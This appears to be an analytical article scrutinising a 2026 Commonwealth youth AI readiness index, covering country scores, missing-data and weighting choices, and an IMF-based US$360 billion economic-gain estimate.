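South Africa came 13th with a score of 56.8. Gibson reports that in the survey behind this score, 88.2% of young respondents expected to use AI for education or work within a year, and about half already used it to study. These figures probably come from the same UNDP poll as India's, so they may be based on only about 300 young people.

The employment figures are much worse. The think tank puts unemployment at 46.3% of young South Africans in the labour force, and says 39.6% of all young people are outside employment, education and training. The labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so the 46.3% leaves out most students and anyone who has given up looking. The 39.6% is a share of all young South Africans, who number about 16 million, so it comes to 6.3 million people.

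Gibson does not give the number who have jobs. If half of young South Africans are in the labour force, 53.7% of that half, or 27% of all young people, are working. That is roughly 4.3 million, two million fewer than are outside work, education and training. Workers would outnumber that group only if nearly three-quarters of young people were in the labour force, which is unlikely because so many teenagers are still at school.

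The same estimate casts some doubt on the survey. If 27% of young people work and 39.6% do not work, study or train, that leaves only about a third in full-time education. Yet about half of the respondents said they used AI for study. Some may have meant learning on their own, or combined a course with a job, but the survey probably also reached too many students and too few of the worst-off young people.

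A country may not be ready for AI when so many of its young people have no job in which to use it. The think tank defines readiness as how well placed young people are to benefit from AI, and most of the financial benefit comes through work. A 24-year-old who can analyse data with a chatbot but has no employer or customers earns nothing from the skill.

The think tank could fairly reply that readiness means preparation. South Africa's unemployment long predates chatbots, and an index that marked countries down heavily for it would mostly measure the state of their economies. AI skills may also help people find work or create it for themselves. With that definition, though, South Africa's score is evidence that its young people are prepared to use AI, but not that they will gain much from it.

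The evidence on youth entrepreneurship is not very encouraging either. In South Africa, 90.9% of the 18-to-29-year-olds setting up businesses were doing so at least partly because jobs were scarce, the highest share in the seven Commonwealth countries with similar data. Only 0.8% of South Africans that age owned an established business.

The 0.8% looks worse than it is. These findings are worded like those of the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an annual international survey that counts a business as established once it has paid wages for more than three and a half years. If that is the source, few people in their early twenties in any country could own an established business. The 90.9% is more worrying, because people who start a business for lack of a job often have little money to put into it.

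Some of the other South African findings are not about young people. In research from 2024 and 2025, 63% of employed adults admitted relying on AI-generated information without checking it. Gibson notes that this survey did not specifically examine young people, and employed adults are an especially poor guide to them in a country where so few of them have jobs. The dates and wording fit the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey that ranked Canada 44th for AI training. In that survey, the figure across all 47 countries was about two-thirds, so South Africans may be no more careless than anyone else.

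Among South African entrepreneurs aged 18 to 64, 49.2% expected AI tools to be very important to their operations over the next three years, but this figure is not specific to young people.

### Did training partnerships raise South Africa's score?

The headline of Mzekandaba's article credits training partnerships with spurring the country's readiness. The think tank points to two of them.

A March 2026 agreement between Google and South Africa's higher education department provides an initial 10,000 scholarships for professional qualifications in subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and data analysis. They are for students and teachers at public universities and training colleges, with a focus on townships and rural areas. Microsoft works with the Youth Employment Service, a business-backed organisation that places unemployed young people in year-long jobs. In May 2026 the two reported that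 more than 70,000 young people had taken part in their digital learning programmes.

These schemes are worthwhile but small. The scholarships would cover one young South African in 1,600 even if educators took none. Adding the 70,000 digital learning participants brings the total to about one in 200, though taking part could mean anything from an hour online to a full course.

The partnerships therefore cannot explain much of South Africa's score, unless the index gives credit for having a programme regardless of its size. The Google scheme also does little for the 6.3 million people outside work, education and training, because it is for people already at a university or college. The Youth Employment Service addresses their situation more directly, since it offers a job as well as a course.

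Mzekandaba adds that South African enrolments in AI courses on Coursera, an online learning platform, rose 75% in a year. This suggests growing interest, but one person can enrol in several courses, and the figure covers all ages.

Government policy has moved more slowly. Mzekandaba describes South Africa as "a bit behind" on AI policy and links to a report that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had withdrawn the draft national AI policy. The withdrawal probably had little effect on the readiness score, as none of the index's five named components covers national policy. It could still affect young people later, because without a policy, schools and colleges have less guidance on what to teach, and companies such as Google and Microsoft have more influence over it.

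### Mauritius: a high score from partial evidence

Mauritius came eighth with 64.4, the best result in Africa by 7.6 points. But according to allAfrica, the think tank had data for only 61 of the 102 indicators, and the other 41 are blank.

That is 40% of the indicators, whereas Mauritius's data-gap score is 49.4, so the score cannot be a simple share. The coverage does not include the formula. The white paper, as quoted in The Tribune, calls the measure "weighted", which suggests something like this:

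data-gap score = 100 × (combined weight of the missing indicators ÷ combined weight of all indicators)

If this is right, Mauritius's 41 missing indicators carry 49.4% of the weight and the 61 with data carry 50.6%. A missing indicator therefore counts, on average, about 1.45 times as much as one with data. The same calculation for the Bahamas gives a ratio of about 1.5, which is close enough to make the formula plausible.

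Such a pattern also has an obvious explanation, since international agencies publish many figures on electricity, networks and schooling for nearly every country, but few surveys measure young people's AI skills. If the components count equally, each of the few skills indicators carries more weight.

Other formulas could produce the same numbers. For example, the think tank might treat old evidence, or evidence about all ages, as partly missing.

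The data-gap score is only a warning about missing data. How the think tank treated missing data when it calculated the readiness score matters more. Suppose a country has data for six of ten equally weighted indicators. It averages 70 on those six, and other countries average 40 on the four it lacks.

| Treatment of the four blanks | Calculation | Score | Meets a benchmark of 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
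| Leave them out | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Fill them with other countries' average | (6 × 70 + 4 × 40) ÷ 10 | 58 | Yes |
| Leave them out, then deduct half a point for each 1% missing | 70 − 20 | 50 | No |
| Count them as zero | (6 × 70 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 | 42 | No |

The country's score varies by 28 points although nothing about its young people has changed.

Each way of handling missing data has a drawback. Leaving blanks out helps countries that have never measured their weaknesses. Filling them with an average makes every poorly documented country look typical. Deducting points for them or counting them as zero lowers the scores of countries with weak statistics, even if their young people are doing well.

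Mauritius scored 64.4, which is too high for the think tank to have counted blanks as zero. If it had done so and weighted every indicator equally, Mauritius could have scored at most 59.8, even with perfect marks on all 61 indicators for which it had data. With the weights implied by the data-gap score, the maximum would have been 50.6. The think tank must therefore have left the blanks out, estimated them, or made a smaller deduction for them.

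The simplest option is to leave them out. If the think tank did that and both scores use the same weights, 64.4 covers only about half of what the index is meant to measure. Mauritius's score with full data could then be anywhere from 33, if it scored the minimum on everything missing, to 82, if it scored the maximum.

Neither extreme is realistic. Mauritius would miss the benchmark if it averaged below 41 on the missing half of the indicators, 23 points lower than its average on the indicators with data. It would fall behind South Africa's current score if it averaged below 49.

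A drop of 23 points is possible, because countries often do better on networks than on skills. But Mauritius is fairly rich by African standards and has widespread schooling, so it would probably still meet the benchmark. Its first place in Africa is less certain, and its exact rank of eighth deserves little weight.

Some index builders avoid the problem by leaving out countries with too little data, as the Commonwealth did with six small states in its 2023 youth index. If the Ayre Think Tank had required evidence for at least half of the total weight, the Bahamas would have dropped out and Mauritius would have stayed in by less than one percentage point. But small states already struggle to get attention, and an index that omits them gives their governments no reason to collect better data.

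The difficulty is common in this field. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, lists "data blind spots" among five structural problems with AI readiness indexes.

### Nigeria: high hopes and 0.8 out of ten

Nigeria was the lowest-ranked country to meet the benchmark, in 15th place with a score of 54.5 (Aro-Lambo, 2026, *90% Of Nigerian Youths Expect To Use AI For Education, Work*). It has an estimated 65.7 million people aged 15 to 29, about four times as many as South Africa.

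About 90% of the young Nigerians surveyed expected to use AI for education or work within a year. Aro-Lambo reports that this was the highest share among the Commonwealth countries surveyed. India and South Africa were only a point or two behind, though, and that gap is well within the margin of error for samples this small.

EconoTimes reports that Nigeria also scored 0.8 out of 10 on measures of "conventional digital capability". The coverage doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means ordinary computer skills, such as copying files, attaching them to emails or using spreadsheet formulas, rather than skill with AI tools.

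The two findings are compatible. Anyone who can type or speak into a phone can use a chatbot, so a young Nigerian who has never opened a spreadsheet may reasonably expect to use AI. Computer skills still matter, although some people would argue that they matter less now that an AI system can build the spreadsheet. Somebody has to notice when the spreadsheet is wrong, which is difficult for a person who has never used one, and many office jobs still require these skills.

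The country probably passed despite such a low result because the index averages its components, so a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

The index's actual weight for conventional digital capability was not found, so this calculation assumes it is worth 10 of the 100 points. Nigeria's score of 0.8 out of 10 then gives it 0.8 points, and it needs another 52.2 of the remaining 90 to reach 53. That is 58% of the remaining points, not much more than the 53% it would need if it had scored equally well on every component. The table below repeats the calculation for heavier weights.

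| Assumed weight, in points out of 100 | Points Nigeria gets | Share of the other points needed for 53 | Share of the other points needed for its actual 54.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 58% | 60% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 64% | 66% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 72% | 74% |

If digital capability were one of five equal components, it would have a weight of 20, and Nigeria would have to have done about as well on the other four as Mauritius did overall.

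Fiji is a clearer example of the effect. It came 12th with 56.9, just ahead of South Africa, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's article *Fiji leads Pacific in AI study, ranks 12th in Commonwealth* (2026). It scored 9.9 out of 10 for using and creating with AI and 9.3 for motivation and confidence, even though the think tank found significant gaps in digital skills and infrastructure. If the index had five equal components, those two would supply 38.4 of Fiji's 56.9 points, and its average on the other three would be about 3.1 out of 10.

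Fiji's score of 9.9 is odd given the 2025 survey that PINA cites, in which 62.5% of young Fijians had used AI for their studies and 49.3% for work. Those figures are high, but far from 100%. The score makes more sense if the think tank set the top of the scale at or near the best result among the countries with data. It would then mean that Fiji did better than nearly every other country surveyed, which is less impressive when few countries were surveyed.

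This strengthens the suspicion that the UNDP poll affected the ranking. At least five of the seven Commonwealth countries in that poll met the benchmark (Australia, India, Fiji, South Africa and Nigeria), compared with at most ten of the 49 outside it. The results for the other two, Pakistan and Bangladesh, were not found. Australia would surely have passed anyway, but the other four all have a GDP per head below $10,000, and no country that poor outside the poll is known to have passed.

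This is not proof, because UNDP may have chosen countries where young people really are unusually active online, and three of the 15 countries that met the benchmark remain unidentified. The think tank could settle the question by recalculating every score without the survey questions and publishing the new ranks.

It could also use a method that limits how far high scores can offset low ones. Since 2010 the United Nations has calculated its Human Development Index with a geometric mean, which multiplies the component scores and takes a root, so one very low score reduces the total much more than it would in an ordinary average. Suppose again that there are five equal components, and that Nigeria scored 0.8 on digital capability and 6.6 on each of the others. The ordinary average is 5.4 out of 10, which matches its actual result, but the geometric mean is 4.3, far below the benchmark.

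Other countries' scores would drop too, so the think tank would have to choose a new benchmark. But the drop would be small for countries with even results and large for countries like Nigeria and Fiji.

Offsetting is reasonable only if one strength can replace another. A good teacher may make up for a young person's slow connection, but enthusiasm is a weaker substitute for skill. Someone who is eager to use AI at work but cannot use a computer will struggle to get an office job.

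The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warned in its July 2026 study *Unlocking the Potential* that weak infrastructure, limited digital access and skills shortages could hold back Nigeria's gains from AI, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Opportunity Hinges On Power, Broadband, Skills* (2026). The IMF expects AI's effect across the region to depend on whether it spreads beyond cities and digitally advanced companies. On that view, it is a good start that 90% of young Nigerians expect to use AI, but this does not make up for a skills score close to zero.

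### Ghana and the cut-off

Ghana finished 17th, 1.8 points short of the benchmark, according to The Herald Ghana's *Ghana Ranks as FIFTH Africa Nation for Youth AI Readiness* (2026). Its score was therefore 51.2, which is 3.3 points below Nigeria's. The table shows that countries near the benchmark had similar scores.

| Rank | Country | Readiness score | Distance from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
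| 12 | Fiji | 56.9 | +3.9 |
| 13 | South Africa | 56.8 | +3.8 |
| 14 | not identified | 54.5 to 56.8 | +1.5 to +3.8 |
| 15 | Nigeria | 54.5 | +1.5 |
| 16 | Seychelles | 51.2 to 53 | −1.8 to 0 |
| 17 | Ghana | 51.2 | −1.8 |

In its releases, the think tank classes Nigeria as ready and Ghana as not ready. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the scores have margins of error, so it is worth checking how easily either country's classification could change.

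A small change in the weights would take Nigeria below 53. If digital capability counts for 20% of the index, raising it to 23% and shrinking the other weights in proportion would be enough. If it counts for 10%, raising it to 13% would do the same. Few people could confidently justify a weight of 20% over one of 23%.

Missing data could also change whether Nigeria and Ghana meet the benchmark. No data-gap score was found for either country, but suppose both scored 49.4, as Mauritius did, and the think tank excluded missing indicators from its averages. Nigeria would fall below the benchmark if it averaged less than about 51.5 on the missing indicators, only three points lower than on those with data. Ghana would meet it if it averaged about 55 on the missing indicators, less than four points higher than on those with data. Differences of that size between two halves of an index are common.

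The data therefore cannot support a sharp line between Nigeria and Ghana, though they can support broader distinctions. Singapore is 26.4 points ahead of Ghana, and no modest change in the weights or the data would close that gap. The think tank could have reflected this by grouping countries into bands, with every country from Fiji to Ghana in the same band.

The choice of benchmark matters because so many people live in countries that scored near it. If it were 55, Nigeria would fail, and 9% of the Commonwealth's young people would no longer live in a country that met it. If it were 51, Ghana and Seychelles would pass, and at least five African countries would meet it instead of three.

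Kenya missed the Ayre benchmark and finished 22nd, but the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked it ahead of South Africa, Mauritius and Nigeria for government AI readiness, according to Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index*.

Ghana's result is also open to question because UNDP polled young Nigerians but not young Ghanaians. If Nigeria earned high marks for enthusiasm from that poll, and the think tank had no comparable survey for Ghana, the 3.3-point gap between the two countries may reflect where UNDP polled as much as any difference between their young people.

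## Rwanda, Togo and Malawi: what holds countries below the benchmark

Nearly everyone in Rwanda and Togo lives within range of a 4G network, but both countries missed the benchmark by more than ten points. Malawi came last with a readiness score of 26.3, behind Lesotho at 27.8 and Tuvalu at 31.6, as Musoke (2026) reports in *Will Uganda's Youth Power the Ai Economy*.

The table below gives the think tank's published figures, as reported by RNA News, EconoTimes, Musoke and allAfrica's *Le Togo pourrait gagner 172 millions de dollars supplémentaires en dix ans* (2026). A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure.

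| Measure | Togo | Rwanda | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 37 | 47 | 56 |
| Readiness score | 42.6 | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| Population with 4G coverage | 99.7% | 98.8% | – |
| Population with electricity | – | 72% | about 20% |
| Price of mobile data | 9.46% of average monthly income | "comparatively affordable" | – |
| Young people who own a phone or computer | – | – | – |
| Young people who use the internet | 44.9% | – | – |

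Coverage is the easiest of these measures to do well on. It is the share of people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone, so a network company can raise it just by building masts. To use a chatbot, a young person also needs a device, somewhere to charge it and enough money for data.

### Togo: covered but offline

Togo is a French-speaking country that joined the Commonwealth in 2022. If its figures for 4G coverage and internet use describe the same people, about 55% of young Togolese live within range of 4G but do not use the internet, and only 0.3% live out of range, so building more masts would bring almost nobody online.

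The two figures are not exactly comparable, though. The coverage figure is for the whole population, while allAfrica's wording suggests that the internet use data may leave out some young people. The article also gives no date for that data, and an old survey would understate use today.

Price is one reason so many young people in Togo are offline. Mobile data costs 9.46% of the average monthly income, and more than a fifth of income for the poorest 40%. The UN's Broadband Commission aims for basic broadband to cost less than 2% of monthly income. To meet that target, Togo's prices would have to fall by almost four-fifths for someone on the average income, and by at least nine-tenths for the poorest 40%.

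Cheaper data would not fix unreliable connections. In a survey of Togolese businesses, 74.4% of respondents reported interruptions. Household connections are probably no more reliable, since companies have more to lose from an outage and more money to spend on avoiding one.

Affordable data does not guarantee that people go online. The think tank considers mobile data in Rwanda comparatively affordable, but the International Telecommunication Union estimates that only about a third of Rwandans of all ages used the internet in 2023. Many people who can afford a little data each month cannot afford a smartphone.

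Device ownership is therefore the most important gap in the table. In India nearly every young person goes online, but about a third do not own a phone. Some of the 44.9% in Togo probably borrow a phone too.

### Malawi: electricity first

People without electricity at home can charge a phone at a shop, at a neighbour's house or from a small solar panel. But charging takes money or time, so they have good reason to save the battery for calls and payments. Laptops are much harder to keep running, and a school without power cannot run a computer room, even if it has good teachers.

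Electricity alone would not move Malawi far up the ranking. If the index had five equal components, and electricity access made up a third of one of them on a scale from 0% to 100%, connecting every home in Malawi would add about 5.3 points. That would bring the country level with Tuvalu, in 54th place.

Electricity would help much more than a composite index shows, because it would also make it easier for young people to own devices, practise skills and study in the evening. Such an index adds up obstacles as if they were separate, but a lack of electricity makes most of the others worse.

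Malawi's government has called the index a wake-up call, Luka reports in *Govt Admits Global Youth AI Readiness Index a Wake-Up Call*. If the government acts on it, new electricity connections would probably help most young Malawians more than an AI course would.

### What pulls Rwanda down?

Rwanda's result is harder to explain, because the country has a reputation as one of Africa's keenest adopters of digital technology but scored well below others in the region. Musoke gives scores of 48.7 for Kenya, 47.0 for Uganda and 45.5 for Tanzania, all at least 7.4 points above Rwanda's.

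None of the coverage gives Rwanda's component scores, but they can be roughly estimated. The Bahamas, which has slightly less 4G coverage than Rwanda but universal electricity and far more people online, scored 8.2 out of 10 for meaningful access. Rwanda's access score is presumably lower, perhaps 6. The think tank didn't have enough evidence to assess young Rwandans' confidence. If it left that component out and weighted the other four equally, Rwanda's scores for education, digital capability and use of AI would average only about 3.1 out of 10.

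The real formula is more complicated, as the Bahamas' score showed. But if Rwanda did reasonably well on access, it must have done badly in other areas to score 38.1.

The comparison with Togo also suggests that networks are not the main problem. Rwanda has almost the same coverage as Togo and apparently cheaper data, yet it scored 4.5 points lower. Togo got just 2.5 out of 10 for education and training, so Rwanda must have scored even lower in that category or done worse than Togo in another.

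Digital skills are one possible explanation. According to allAfrica, the think tank had no direct data on young Togolese people's digital or AI skills. If Rwanda has such data and the results are poor, it may have lost points for a weakness that the think tank could not directly measure in Togo.

The evidence on AI use may also have hurt Rwanda.

### Counting conversations with one AI assistant

The think tank had no representative survey of how young Rwandans use AI. It used data on conversations between people of all ages and one AI assistant, which RNA News does not name.

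One candidate is Claude. Its maker, Anthropic, tracks how people around the world use it in the Anthropic Economic Index. The data was last updated in June 2026, early enough for the think tank to use. But nothing in the coverage confirms that it did, and other AI companies have published usage data too.

If the data did come from Anthropic, it counts conversations and not people. The company uses automated tools to sort a sample of conversations by task, such as fixing software or writing an essay. It has also published a usage score for countries, which works roughly like this:

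usage score = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country with 0.2% of the working-age population and 0.02% of the use would score 0.1, a tenth of what its size would predict.

This kind of data can easily understate how many young people in a low-income country use AI. A student who uses only ChatGPT, or the assistant built into WhatsApp, does not appear in Claude's figures. Friends who share a phone may also share an account. Anthropic has required Claude's users to be at least 18, so the data should exclude the youngest part of the index's age range.

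It can also give the wrong idea of what people use AI for. Suppose 50 software developers in the capital, Kigali, each have 100 conversations with the assistant in a month, and 5,000 students have one each. Half of the 10,000 conversations then come from developers, who make up about 1% of the users. Foreign staff of aid agencies and businesses would skew the results in the same way, because AI companies usually identify a user's country by internet connection, not nationality.

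Comparing countries is the bigger problem. Fiji scored 9.9 out of 10 for using and creating with AI, apparently helped by a survey in which young people described their own habits. A survey can count someone who has tried a chatbot a few times as a user, but the same person barely shows up in a company's conversation data. Rwanda might have scored much higher with the kind of evidence Fiji had.

Other sources would solve only part of this problem. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses website traffic to compare countries and demographic groups, so it does not depend on one company's records. But website traffic can miss people who use a phone app or a chatbot inside a messaging service.

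Surveys of young people are closer to what the index needs, but the existing ones are small. Researchers from the charity Restless Development, Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge collected 1,864 responses in March 2026 for the charity's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The responses came from more than 65 countries, an average of fewer than 29 per country, and Rwanda, Togo and Malawi were not among the eleven countries with the most responses.

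That survey also found that some young people avoid AI because of poor technology or infrastructure, while others do so for ethical reasons or from personal choice. Low use therefore does not always mean that something is holding people back.

The think tank calls for better public information on how young Rwandans use AI. Rwanda's statistics office could provide much of it cheaply by adding two or three questions to a national household survey.

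### The five priorities

The think tank recommends five priorities. Mzekandaba lists them for South Africa, which met the benchmark, and RNA News lists the same five for Rwanda, which finished 34 places lower, so they are general recommendations rather than a diagnosis of any one country. The table matches each priority to the obstacle it seems to address.

| Priority | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
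| Affordable and reliable access to technology | High prices, interruptions and lack of power | Malawi's electricity supply |
| Education that develops practical skills | Too few trained teachers | Togo's low score for education |
| Stronger routes from training into employment and enterprise | Too few jobs | Young Togolese who start businesses because jobs are scarce |
| AI tools suited to local languages and needs | Tools that work badly in local languages | Togo's languages other than French |
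| Safeguards that let young people question automated decisions | Unfair decisions that nobody can challenge | None in the coverage of these countries |

The case for better access is fairly strong. The economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied 12 African countries where undersea cables brought fast internet. They found that employment rose in the places that got faster connections, including among less educated workers. But their study predates chatbots and measured the effect of faster internet, not cheaper data.

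EdTech Hub's *Learners in the Age of AI* (2026) found that AI-driven individual teaching works best where teachers are most involved. This may limit how far poor countries can use AI to make up for a shortage of teachers. Togo has a relatively low proportion of trained teachers, so it may benefit less from such software than countries that need it less.

The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Future of Learning* (2026) warns that results from controlled studies do not always carry over to large-scale use, where incentives and capacity can be very different. Togo's effort is still small. In August 2026 the government began training 101 specialists to run new teaching laboratories where pupils and students can experiment with technology. That is about one specialist for every 25,000 of the country's roughly 2.5 million people aged 15 to 29.

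The third priority, routes into work, matters because many young people in these countries will have to create their own jobs. A 2022 survey found that 24.7% of Togolese aged 18 to 29 were starting or running a new business, and 83.9% of them gave a lack of jobs as one of their reasons.

A randomised trial in Togo provides good evidence on how to help owners of very small businesses. Francisco Campos and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 2017, divided 1,500 owners into three equal groups. One group received conventional business training, another took a course in personal initiative that taught them to look for opportunities and plan ahead, and the third received no training. Over two years, the initiative course raised profits by 30%. Conventional training raised them by 11%, a difference too small to rule out chance. The trial did not involve AI, but it suggests that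 the content of a course matters a great deal, so a government that counts only how many people it has trained may learn little about whether the training works.

There is less evidence for AI in local languages. AI systems handle French relatively well, but Togo scored below 40 out of 100 for digital support across all the languages its people speak. In September 2026 the government began public tests of "Voix du Togo" ("Voice of Togo"), a project to build AI tools for Ewe, Kabiye and Moba. It plans to extend the project to about 50 languages. If the tools can hold a spoken conversation, they could also help people who cannot read well. The project is too new to have shown results.

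Local needs can matter as much as language. More than 80% of Malawians rely on small-scale farming, and Nation Online's *AI bridges extension gap* (2026) describes AI as filling a gap in the advice farmers receive. Farming advice is a more relevant use of AI for most young Malawians than drafting office reports. Testing whether it works would require comparing the harvests of farmers who get the advice with those of similar farmers who do not.

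Safeguards differ from the other factors because they are better seen as protection for people who already use AI systems, or who are judged by banks and employers that do, than as a way to improve readiness. A young person whose loan application an app rejects should be able to find out why and challenge the decision. But a lack of safeguards is unlikely to explain why Malawi came last, and the coverage offers no evidence that they would improve any country's readiness.

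The think tank also urges governments, educators and development partners to study the barriers in each country before deciding where to invest. This may be its most useful recommendation, because it doesn't rank its five priorities or estimate their costs, and a government with a small budget needs to know both.

### Rwanda's response

Rwanda has started with institutions and teaching. In June 2026 the government set up the Rwanda AI Agency to coordinate the development and responsible use of AI. Four months later the agency called for proposals for a national AI skills curriculum in English and in Kinyarwanda, which nearly all Rwandans speak. The curriculum is to include training for people who work in farming, healthcare and community digital education, so it could reach young adults who have already left school.

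The curriculum does not exist yet, so it had no effect on the 2026 score. The agency was only five months old when the think tank published the index.

The teacher training is further along. By the end of 2025, the education ministry, the Rwanda Basic Education Board and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had given AI training to more than 5,000 teachers, about one in twenty of Rwanda's roughly 100,000 schoolteachers. The training continued into 2026. Starting with teachers fits what EdTech Hub found about their importance. RNA News does not report how long the training lasted or whether it changed what happened in classrooms.

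These measures address the areas where Rwanda is probably weakest, but they will do little for people without electricity. If young Rwandans lack electricity at the same rate as the rest of the population, about 1.1 million of the country's four million young people have none.

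## The claim of a US$360 billion economic divide

The most quoted number from the Ayre Index is the US$360 billion "divide", the difference between two groups of countries' projected gains from AI. According to EconoTimes, under the moderate scenario AI would make the 15 countries that met the benchmark a combined US$389.2 billion richer after ten years, and the other 41 a combined US$29.2 billion richer.

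These figures show how much larger each country's annual GDP would be in the tenth year with AI than without it. They are not totals of the gains over the ten years.

### The IMF study behind the figure

The coverage attributes the scenarios to the International Monetary Fund but does not name a study. The source is almost certainly *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), because its percentage gains closely match the think tank's sums.

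South Africa offers the clearest check because Gibson reports all three estimates for it, which are US$4.699 billion (conservative), US$9.184 billion (moderate) and US$13.670 billion (optimistic). The highest is 2.909 times the lowest. In the IMF paper, the gains for South Africa's group of countries are 1.1% and 3.2%, and their ratio is also 2.909.

Cerutti and colleagues begin with total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They assume that AI raises it by a certain percentage in one benchmark country, and then scale that gain for everyone else:

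productivity gain = benchmark country's gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark country's preparedness × exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is the IMF's index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 if a country can obtain AI technology freely, and less if it cannot. Emerging economies average 0.50 on preparedness and the United States scores 0.77, so an emerging economy with the same exposure as the United States would get about 65% of its productivity gain.

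The economists then feed these gains into a model of the world economy with three sectors. One contains the tradable industries most exposed to AI, such as finance, telecoms and computing. Firms in the model respond to higher productivity by investing more, so GDP rises more than productivity.

The paper's two main scenarios differ only in how much they assume AI will raise productivity. For the United States, the ten-year gain is 1.5% in the low scenario and 4.3% in the high one. World GDP ends up 1.3% higher in the first and nearly 4% higher in the second. Both scenarios assume that every country has full access to AI.

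The table shows the ten-year GDP gains for the groups that contain Commonwealth countries. The midpoints are simple averages of the two scenarios.

| IMF group | Low | High | Midpoint | Commonwealth members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% | 3.15% | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% | 2.95% | Cyprus, Malta |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.15% | South Africa |
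| Emerging economies in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | Brunei, India, Malaysia, Pakistan |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.8% | Bangladesh, Cameroon, Nigeria |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% | 1.45% | the other 41 |

The United States gains more than any of these groups, at 1.8% to 5.4%.

The paper has no moderate scenario, so the think tank appears to have created one by taking the midpoint, since US$9.184 billion is halfway between South Africa's other two figures. That is a sensible shortcut, but Cerutti and colleagues never say the midpoint is the most likely outcome. They call their results "suggestive scenarios rather than definitive estimates".

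### Rebuilding the country estimates

If the think tank simply multiplied each country's GDP by its group's midpoint, dividing each estimate by the country's GDP should give that midpoint. The table does this with approximate 2024 GDP figures. The estimates come from Ayre Think Tank for Canada, allAfrica for Mauritius, Free Press Journal for India, Gibson for South Africa and RNA News for Rwanda.

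| Country | Rank | Moderate estimate | GDP in 2024 | Estimate as a share of GDP | IMF midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5 | C$100.85 billion | C$3.1 trillion | 3.3% | 3.15% |
| Mauritius | 8 | US$234 million | US$15 billion | 1.6% | 1.45% |
| India | 11 | US$79.1 billion | US$3.9 trillion | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| South Africa | 13 | US$9.184 billion | US$400 billion | 2.3% | 2.15% |
| Rwanda | 47 | US$237 million | US$14.3 billion | 1.7% | 1.45% |

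The shares are mostly a little above the midpoints, as they would be if the think tank had used a later year's GDP. Ghana's estimate also suggests a later year. The Herald Ghana gives it as US$1.66 billion, which at 1.45% implies a GDP of about US$114 billion. Ghana's GDP was only about US$83 billion in 2024, but its currency rose sharply against the dollar in 2025.

The other published figures are also consistent with the IMF rates. Rwanda's range is US$115 million to US$360 million, and both ends match the "rest of the world" rates applied to a GDP of US$16.4 billion. The optimistic figures for Mauritius (US$355 million) and Togo (US$262 million, against a moderate US$172 million, according to allAfrica) are about 1.5 times the moderate ones, as expected from the IMF rates. Cameroun24's *L’IA pourrait rapporter 1 milliard de dollars à l’économie* reports US$1.061 billion for Cameroon, which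 implies a GDP of about US$59 billion at the low-income rate, a plausible figure.

The Bahamas is an exception, but probably only because its figure was reported differently. The Tribune gives a gain of "up to" US$348 million. At the moderate rate, that would require a GDP of US$24 billion, about 50% more than the country's actual GDP. At the optimistic rate of 2.2%, it would require US$15.8 billion, which is close to the actual figure. The Bahamian headline therefore seems to use the optimistic scenario, while most other countries' headlines use the moderate one. At the moderate rate used for Rwanda, the Bahamian gain would be about US$229 million.

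The dollar figures are also smaller than a literal reading of "after ten years" would give, because they are based on today's GDP. If India's economy grew by 6% a year, it would be 79% larger in a decade, and 2% of it would be about US$142 billion instead of US$79.1 billion.

### Does youth readiness affect the gain?

Rwanda finished 39 places below Mauritius and scored 26.3 points less, yet its estimated gain is US$3 million larger because its economy is slightly bigger. Working backwards from the IMF rate gives an economy of US$16.4 billion for Rwanda and US$16.1 billion for Mauritius.

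If the think tank had scaled the estimated gains in proportion to its readiness scores, Rwanda's would have been about US$140 million, compared with US$234 million for Mauritius. A country's estimate evidently does not depend on its readiness score.

The model does include a different kind of readiness through the IMF's preparedness index, which covers whole economies. But the model uses group averages, so Singapore and Canada both get 3.15%, even though Singapore scores 0.80 on the index and Canada 0.71.

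The averages are crudest for the 41 Commonwealth countries that the IMF paper doesn't list. (A different set of 41 countries missed the benchmark; Mauritius and Fiji are unlisted but met it.) Cerutti and colleagues put unlisted countries into "rest of the world" and give that group the preparedness and exposure of low-income countries. They also assume that industries heavily exposed to AI make up 6.4% of the group's economy, compared with 14.1% for the advanced group.

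That description fits Mauritius poorly, since financial services alone make up more than a tenth of its economy. It also doesn't suit the Bahamas, which is about as rich as Cyprus, though it may be fair for Malawi. Mauritius, which the think tank ranks eighth, gets the lowest rate in the table, below those for Nigeria and Pakistan, mainly because the IMF economists did not model it separately. With South Africa's rate, it would gain about US$347 million, almost 50% more than the published estimate.

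The model is also not specific to young people. It leaves out unemployment, so South Africa's figure of US$9.184 billion does not reflect the 46.3% of its young workforce without a job.

### Where the US$360 billion comes from

The combined economy of the 15 countries is at least six times as large as that of the other 41, and probably about eight times. No Commonwealth country has a midpoint above 3.15%, so a gain of US$389.2 billion requires the 15 to have a combined GDP of at least US$12.4 trillion. None has a midpoint below 1.45%, so the combined GDP of the other 41 cannot exceed about US$2 trillion.

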